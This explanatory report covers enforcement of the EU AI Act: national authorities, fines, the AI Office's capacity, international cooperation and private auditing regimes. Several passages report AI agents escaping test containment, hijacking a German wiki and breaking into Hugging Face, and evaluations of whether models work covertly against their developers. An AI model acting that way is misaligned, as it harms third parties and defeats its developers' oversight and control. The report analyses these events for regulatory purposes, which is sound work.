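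The AI Board coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission, but it can't bind a regulator or settle a dispute. Uuk reports that member states compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices at the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026. The Board also endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. Ireland had chaired that meeting because it held the Council's presidency, which changes hands every six months. The longer term gives the Board no new powers, but it should help the Board follow problems through.

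### Authorities that don't exist yet

Sixteen of the 27 member states had still not properly designated an authority in November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper report that draws on Politico. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia) had no authority at all, and the other ten had made only provisional decisions that needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to start formal proceedings against states that don't meet their obligations.

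The delay matters less for high-risk systems, because the Omnibus postponed the main duties that apply to them. But The Brussels Times reports that since August 2026 national authorities have been responsible for enforcing the Act's bans and transparency rules for all systems outside the AI Office's remit. If a start-up in one of the six countries sells a tool that makes unlabelled deepfakes, that country has no designated AI authority to stop it.

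If a country has no national authority, the tools for convergence can't work there, and the AI Office is weakened too. The Office relies on national authorities for help with inspections, and a country without one presumably can't send the Office a request to investigate.

### A network or one central supervisor

The best argument for a central supervisor is that expertise is scarce. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the EU divided them evenly among 27 national authorities, most would get only one. There are also few frontier developers, so a single office can read all their reports and notice when one company's testing falls behind the others'. And a company can't look for a more lenient supervisor if there is only one.

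A network has better local knowledge. Someone in Lisbon is more likely than someone in Brussels to notice that a chatbot misstates Portuguese benefit rules, or to know how local hospitals use a diagnostic tool. A network also requires smaller political concessions from governments. The Omnibus left supervision of AI in courts, policing and border control with national authorities, which suggests that member states wouldn't readily have accepted a distant supervisor in those areas.

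The other advantage of a network is redundancy, but this depends on which authorities may act. Suppose each of 27 authorities has a 10 percent chance of detecting a serious flaw in an AI system, independently of the others. If any of them can act, the chance that at least one detects the flaw is 1 − 0.9^27, or about 94 percent. With only the 11 authorities that member states had fully designated by November 2026, it is about 69 percent. If only the company's home authority may act, the chance is 10 percent, and a company that can choose its home may find an authority less likely to detect the flaw. A central office with a 60 percent chance would do worse than the full network but much better than a single home authority.

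These figures overstate how reliably the network would catch a flaw. Authorities that lack the same expertise will tend to miss the same flaw, and each may wait for another to pay for the investigation. Having more regulators also makes a mistaken restriction more likely. If each of 27 regulators independently had a 2 percent chance of wrongly restricting a harmless system, there would be a 42 percent chance that at least one did so.

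Even an expert central supervisor can also fail under foreign pressure. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, US President Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so foreign governments can focus their pressure on one institution. Pressuring 27 national authorities at once would be harder, though a small country might give in sooner.

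Whether AI is supervised centrally or nationally should depend mainly on where the evidence is. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen is the same in Finland and Greece, but whether a hiring system treats older applicants unfairly depends partly on local employers and the data they enter. By that test, the EU is right to supervise models centrally and most uses nationally.

It is less clear who should supervise a developer's own products. To help settle this, the AI Board could give several authorities and the AI Office the same anonymised case and compare their conclusions. Widely different conclusions would support more central supervision. The AI Office could also publish how many national requests it receives, how quickly it answers and how often it acts. If it regularly took four months to decline a request, national authorities should regain some power to act, at least in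 urgent cases.

In finance, the EU has moved towards central supervision after the network of national supervisors failed. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, now more than 100, through joint teams of its own and national staff. National authorities supervise the smaller banks under ECB oversight. After money-laundering scandals at Danske Bank and elsewhere, the EU created an anti-money-laundering authority that will directly supervise about 40 of the riskiest financial firms from 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed that ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, supervise crypto-asset firms.

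The joint teams would suit frontier AI because they combine central expertise with knowledge of local markets. The Omnibus already lets the AI Office appoint experts and investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree. The teams could start with products such as the hiring assistant, where the Office and a national authority each see only part of the problem.

### Cooperation beyond the EU

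Most frontier developers are outside the EU, and so are many of the people who know how to test their models. Ten members, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes are mostly research bodies without regulatory powers, and the network can't bind its members or order a company to cooperate.

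Its main contribution is joint testing. In the first pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. If two institutes get different results for the same model, they can look for the cause in their methods. Regulators can then use comparable results even if their laws differ. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, took a similar position in November 2026. She called for more exchange on risk assessment but accepted that countries could monitor models differently.

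Finland and Norway want something more formal. In September 2026 they launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Twenty-two leaders signed it at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, only eight of which were EU members.

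Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also prefers that model but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN would run it. Støre would welcome the G7 or the G20 taking up the proposal (the UK chairs the G20 in 2027).

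The comparison with the IAEA is limited because its inspectors can measure nuclear material and check the amount against a country's records, whereas an AI model's capabilities have to be inferred from tests that go out of date. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call doesn't specify thresholds, create an agency or bind anyone. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France weren't among the first signatories, so the body would have had no agreed access to the countries where nearly all frontier developers are based.

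Companies may offer access before their governments do. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits the companies to allowing some independent testing and giving early warning of dangers. The signatories include France, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google, Meta or the American and Chinese governments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The declaration has no clear means of enforcement. Like the EU's Code, it applies only to companies that choose to sign, but unlike the Code it is not backed by law.

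Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German digital rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already hold developers to account by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking. An agreement probably would take years, but the AI Act generally exempts testing before release, and hacking laws usually apply only after an attack. Neither gives inspectors a right to examine a dangerous model while its developer is still testing it abroad.

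## Enforcing a voluntary code

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act, which binds every provider whether or not it has signed, but not for breaking the Code itself. In a case against a signatory, the Code serves as evidence of what the company should have done. If the company skipped one of the Code's measures, the Commission still has to find that the omission breached Article 53 or 55.

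A signatory that never reports a serious incident has broken both the Code and the Act. But if it reports the incident a day after the Code's deadline, the Commission would still have to show that the delay was too long under the Act.

### From suspicion to sanction

A case can start with a tip. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), people who work with a model provider can report a suspected breach through a secure whistleblower tool, and firms that build products on a model can complain about its provider through their own channel. The general complaint tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, so a member of the public who thinks a model itself breaks the rules has no dedicated channel.

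The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also start a case. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel must give reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to look into the matter, but it doesn't have to.

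| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It must state the legal basis and the purpose |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code | The company's answers were insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Require the company to comply or to reduce a risk | For systemic risks, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern |
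| Market restriction | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission doesn't have to take every step. According to Mondaq, a company that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information already risks a fine. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it demands access or orders a measure. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. Many cases will probably end this way, because the Commission gets a remedy without proving a breach.

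The AI Office's ability to evaluate models will probably be the main limit on enforcement. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, as first adopted, lets the Commission order a company to fix its documentation or copyright policy without testing anything. But before the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious grounds for concern. It therefore can't use this power unless the AI Office can run a convincing evaluation.

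Article 101 requires the Commission to adopt an implementing act setting out the detailed procedure for fining cases, including procedural safeguards, so member states vote on those rules. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The same breach by a signatory and a non-signatory

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each release a model with systemic risk after testing it only in-house. Only Alder has signed the Safety and Security chapter. At each company, an employee uses the whistleblower tool to report that managers skipped outside testing to release the model a month earlier.

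| Stage | Alder (signatory) | Birch (non-signatory) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office already has | A Framework and a Model Report in the Code's format | Birch's own account of how it complies |
| What the Office asks | Whether Alder searched for evaluators, or why it counts the model as similarly safe | How in-house testing satisfies Article 55 |
| Evaluation of the model | The Office can demand access | The same |
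| What the Commission must establish | That Alder departed from the Code and, by doing so, breached the Act | That Birch's tests fell short of the Act |
| Corrective measures and restriction | Available | The same |
| Fine | The Commission must take Alder's commitments under the Code into account | Birch has no such commitments to cite |

Alder's case is simpler. The Code allows a company to skip outside evaluators only in defined circumstances, and Alder can't produce evidence that they applied. Birch never promised to use outside evaluators, and Article 55 doesn't mention them. Birch can send the Office several hundred pages about its own methods and argue that they reflect the state of the art. To rebut that, the Office may have to test Birch's model itself, and it could still conclude that Birch complied.

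A company that signs the Code and then ignores part of it can be easier to penalise than one that never signed, because it agreed in writing to do what it failed to do, which makes negligence harder to deny. The company could still point out that it kept its other commitments.

### How large a fine could be

Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder has a turnover of €8 billion, its maximum fine is €240 million. The fixed amount is higher for developers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €200 million could face a fine of €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover. The 7 percent ceiling that appears in some reports, such as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, applies to companies that break the Act's bans on certain uses of AI.

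In setting a fine up to the maximum, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, but the Act gives no formula. Suppose the Commission starts from 1 percent of turnover, which is €80 million each for Alder and Birch, and reduces Alder's fine by a quarter because it kept its other commitments. Alder would pay €60 million, saving €20 million by having signed.

These sums may not deter a large company. Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales. If releasing the model a month early earned Alder an extra €130 million in profit, an €80 million fine would leave it better off even if it was certain to be caught. With the maximum fine of €240 million, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 54 percent for the early release to lose money on average.

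Market restriction is the stronger threat. If EU customers provide a fifth of Alder's turnover and all of them depend on the new model, a three-month restriction would cost Alder about €400 million in sales. It would also disrupt thousands of firms that did nothing wrong, so the Commission has a reason to hesitate.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. By early December, it had sent binding requests for information, but no fine, market restriction or other corrective decision against a model provider had become public.

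The AI Office sent the first requests in late August. One set, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq reports that the other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

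Dialogue is quicker than a formal request, but it depends on what a company chooses to hand over. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their summer incidents before its powers began, as The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported. Both also supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

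The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them took place in Europe and which models were involved. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

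Formal proceedings may follow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open them against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as "investigating" both companies, which was accurate in the everyday sense, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

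Four months without a decision is not unusual for the Commission. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic would have replaced the models concerned several times.

The record on incident reports is harder to interpret. OpenAI filed a formal report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the report was meant to fulfil. Yet a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a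 platform for sharing software. Euractiv adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

Virkkunen told journalists that companies send reports but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Stricter deadlines wouldn't help in those cases, because the Code's reporting period starts only when a company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

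### Does the Act cover the Hugging Face break-in?

The most serious of these incidents is also the hardest to fit into the Act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. The company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

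A regulator would want to know why they let it continue. But the Act mainly covers products on the market, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the model that did most of the work was an internal research model OpenAI never released.

On the narrow reading, the Act doesn't apply, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of models already on the market, which leaves no clear channel for reporting a laboratory accident. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules don't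 cover the testing phase.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier has also said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market.

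Article 55 gives this reading some support. It requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. If the Act did not apply before release, the word "development" would have little purpose. The broad reading also fits the duty's aim, since a dangerous model needs to be assessed before its release.

Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, with the aim of gathering data. OpenAI intended to run its test inside a closed environment, so an accidental escape does not fit this definition well, even though Hugging Face's servers are real.

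| Question | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| When do the duties start? | When the model goes on the market | When large-scale training starts |
| What does Article 2(8) exclude? | All testing before release, whatever its consequences | Testing that stays contained |
| What does "development" in Article 55 mean? | Risks that arise during development but that the provider must deal with by release | Risks to others while development is still going on |
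| Did OpenAI have to control the unreleased model? | Not under the Act | Yes |

The broad reading is reasonable for a model that a company is preparing to release, because the company must assess that model's risks anyway, which requires looking at how it behaved in development. The reading is much weaker for a research model that the company never meant to sell. Article 2(8) makes the exemption depend on when the activity takes place and contains no exception for tests that go wrong. In the Commission's version, the exemption ends once a loss of control affects the EU market. That would be a sensible rule, but judges would have to add a condition that isn't in the text.

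Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, which involved two of its models. If the company had already released one of them, a duty to report could attach to that model even though the other was exempt. A developer that used only unreleased models could then cause the same damage without having to report it.

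Another difficulty is that the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's duties already applied, but the company could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued after 2 August.

The Commission could avoid both problems by concentrating on the models OpenAI has on the market. Under the Code, which OpenAI has signed, an incident involving a similar model can oblige a company to update its risk assessment. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI did this after July and whether it strengthened the safeguards on its released models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether the companies are keeping their commitments under the Code. A bolder approach, mentioned by Bloomberg's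 sources, would test the exemption directly by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Even if the Commission won, the available remedies suit released products better than unreleased models. Keeping a model off the EU market achieves nothing if its developer has no plans to sell it. Pandit also warned that a company can say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. An order to disconnect test models from the internet until the company fixes its containment would be more useful, but it is unclear whether the Commission could issue one for a model still in the laboratory. Narrowing Article 2(8) for models with systemic risk would remove that doubt.

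### Whether the AI Office can do the work

The AI Office's safety unit has roughly 40 people, which is small for this work. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament in a reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Estimates of the whole Office's staff range from about 125 to more than 140.

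The safety unit is still well short of the size the Code's drafters recommended, and the Omnibus calls for enough staff but sets no number. McNeil (2026) reported in July, in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, that the Office was adding 38 people. But if the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic each occupied eight members of the safety unit, only about 24 would remain to read every other company's Model Reports, follow up incidents and deal with companies that haven't signed the Code.

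Outside experts fill part of the gap. The Scientific Panel has more members than the safety unit, but they are advisers and can't run an investigation. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and supports its work on testing and evaluation. The Office has also set aside €9.08 million for contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. These advisers and contractors give the Office knowledge it couldn't easily hire, but its own staff still have to decide which questions to ask and whether the answers are good enough.

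Evaluation also requires access to the model. Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to grant access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos by then. The Commission can now demand access and fine a company that refuses, and it is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

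A legal right to access may still not be enough for the EU to test an American developer's model. The New Indian Express reports that US export control orders contributed to a months-long delay before the EU could test Mythos, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur. The Commission could hardly call a company negligent for refusing to share a model when the company's own government forbids it. The Commission would then have to accept the company's own test results or restrict the model in the EU, and a restriction could turn a safety issue into a trade dispute with the US.

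## Handing the checks to private auditors

A government that can't hire enough specialists can approve private firms to do much of the checking. These firms examine developers and sometimes also write the standards they apply. Under the EU's Code, outside evaluators already test models, but the Commission supervises the developers itself. Private auditors who take over most of that supervision need oversight themselves.

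### The theory of regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It has five parts:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants.
2. It licenses several private regulators in each field, which may be companies or non-profit organisations.
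3. Each developer must buy the services of one of them, but can choose which.
4. The private regulator decides how to achieve the outcomes and supervises its clients directly.
5. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcomes, and can withdraw their licences if they don't.

Suppose a government allows self-driving cars to cause at most one serious injury per 100 million kilometres. One private regulator puts a monitoring device in every car, while another tests each software update in a simulator. Car companies pick the service that suits them, and the government compares the injury rates.

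The private regulators compete on price and on how little they disrupt their clients' work. They aren't supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because the government sets the level of protection for all of them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods of regulation, such as new risk assessment tools or monitoring hardware. Private regulators can also work in several countries and adapt their services to each government's aims. Supporters in industry include Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who argued in 2024 for a market in AI testing companies. But Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances.

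### The race to the most lenient auditor

The main objection is that developers will choose whichever auditor causes them the least trouble. Suppose a strict auditor has a 60 percent chance of finding a problem that delays a model's release, and a lenient one has a 10 percent chance. If a delay costs the developer $50 million, the expected cost is $30 million with the strict auditor and $5 million with the lenient one. The developer saves an expected $25 million by choosing the lenient auditor, which is probably far more than any difference in fees. Strict auditors then lose clients until they relax their standards or close.

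The proposed remedy is for the government to oversee the private regulators and threaten to revoke their licences. This works only if the government catches lenient regulators often enough. If leniency earns a regulator an extra $10 million a year and its licence is worth $40 million, leniency pays unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 25 percent a year.

A government can count car injuries, but it can't wait for a few AI catastrophes to find out which auditor was careless. It would have to judge the quality of the auditors' tests instead, which takes the same scarce experts that the system was meant to save. It would need fewer of them, since examining one audit in five takes less work than carrying out all five. Even so, there is little settled practice to judge the tests against. Evaluation methods are developing more slowly than the systems themselves, according to Krywko, in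 *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The small number of frontier developers makes the problem worse. An auditor with five equally large clients loses a fifth of its income if one of them leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep each client happy.

### Three state laws

No American state has created a full regulatory market, but California and Illinois adopted parts of one in 2026. On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028. California and New York have safety laws for frontier developers, but neither law requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

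| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves auditors | A state agency, if they apply | Nobody; they must register with the agency from 2029 | Nobody; the developer picks one that meets the law's conditions |
| What they check | The risks of an AI system | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the developer meets its duties, including by following its own safety framework |
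| What a developer gains | Evidence it can use in a lawsuit | Nothing directly | It avoids a penalty |
| Who audits the auditor | The agency, which can suspend or end its recognition | The agency, which can investigate complaints | Nobody |

Under California's SB 813, the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must have its criteria and application rules ready by 1 January 2028, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but the law sets no date for the first designation. Applicants propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, so private bodies will write much of the technical detail. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

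The agency can end an organisation's designation for conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping or departures from appropriate standards. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and changes in its funding. It may charge the developer market rates, provided its fee doesn't depend on the result.

Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury can therefore count the audit in the developer's favour and still find the developer liable. As worded, the provision doesn't require a designated organisation to have carried out the audit, so developers have less reason to hire one.

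Earlier versions of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered developers much more legal protection. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. Certification was at first a full defence against claims for injury or property damage. Legislators then reduced it to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and later dropped that too. The early bill was closer to Hadfield and Clark's market, but it would have made a lenient certificate very valuable. The final law gives developers less reason to look for a lenient auditor, but also less reason to be audited at all.

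From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting audits of the internal controls needed to comply with California law. To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, its qualifications, the standards it applies and a description of its procedures. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency publishes this information but doesn't test the auditor's competence, and it must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

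The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor can't check its own work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who had a significant role in the audited work at the client during the previous 12 months. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they can apply for one as soon as it ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law doesn't. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

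The agency can investigate an auditor after receiving a complaint of misconduct, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. But the audit report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. A client with a flattering report has no reason to complain, so complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

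Of the three laws, only SB 315 requires audits. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the premises.

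The report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements, assess the developer's internal controls, and name the people who carried out the audit. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. This system is much more open than California's, and it lets outside experts criticise a poor audit.

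The audit mainly tests whether a developer followed its own framework. If the framework calls only for a multiple-choice virology exam, the auditor can confirm that the company ran the exam. It doesn't have to test the model or decide whether a better framework would have caught more. An auditor could mention weaknesses in the framework in its recommendations, but a developer that has complied with the law doesn't have to act on them.

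The penalty for skipping an audit is also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. If auditors found a serious problem, the resulting delay could cost the company more than the fine, though a company that refused an audit would also have to explain why to customers and investors.

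California has rules for auditors but doesn't require any frontier developer to hire one. Illinois requires an audit but doesn't approve the auditors, and California's register doesn't cover Illinois audits because it is limited to audits for compliance with California law. An auditor removed from that register could presumably still work in Illinois if it met the conditions there.

### The White House accord

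The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

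Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the companies meet to agree on standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from stricter rules, but the accord contains no answer to her question.

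On 3 December, the White House announced two deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired on time may therefore start work before it knows which minimum standards the companies have agreed to. The accord gives officials no penalty to impose on a company that misses either date.

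The accord has still had some effect. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said this work would support its commitments under the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. Apollo will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This work examines the technology in more depth than an Illinois audit has to, but OpenAI decides how long it lasts.

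Even a respected evaluator may depend on the company it examines. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813. METR also ran the analysis on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and an evaluator that had to buy the credits might have examined less evidence. But a public fund for such costs would remove the doubt about bias.

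### What went wrong at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of its work to people inside the industry. Under a scheme Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected some of its own employees to approve designs on the FAA's behalf. They remained on Boeing's payroll and reported to Boeing managers. The FAA could handle any part of an aircraft's approval itself, but it delegated much of the work on the 737 MAX.

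The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could set it off repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a mistaken activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing hadn't given this result to the FAA. The committee also documented cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns but didn't pass them on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

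The FAA was badly placed to notice because its office for overseeing Boeing had around 45 staff, while about 1,500 Boeing employees worked under the delegation. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but according to a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the system didn't learn of the change. The safety analysis they accepted therefore covered a weaker version of the software.

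The reviewers' dependence on Boeing was a known weakness of the scheme, and FAA oversight was supposed to compensate for it. But the FAA didn't have enough staff and information to recheck the most important delegated decisions itself. Congress moved towards fixing this in December 2020, when it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and to validate assumptions about pilots' reactions before delegating decisions on critical design features.

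The comparison with AI audits has limits. The Boeing employees approved designs for the government, whereas an Illinois auditor only reports on compliance. Illinois also requires an outside firm, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest at Boeing. But neither state requires officials to recheck any audits.

California has part of the safeguard. Its agency can obtain information from a registered auditor and investigate the auditor's work, but only after a complaint. SB 813 adds yearly reports, which cover an organisation's methods and funding rather than the quality of particular audits.

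Illinois officials have less power to check an auditor's work. They can ask for an audit report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, which could include the evidence needed to judge that work. The law exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public disclosure if the state obtains them, yet it gives officials no clear right to demand them.

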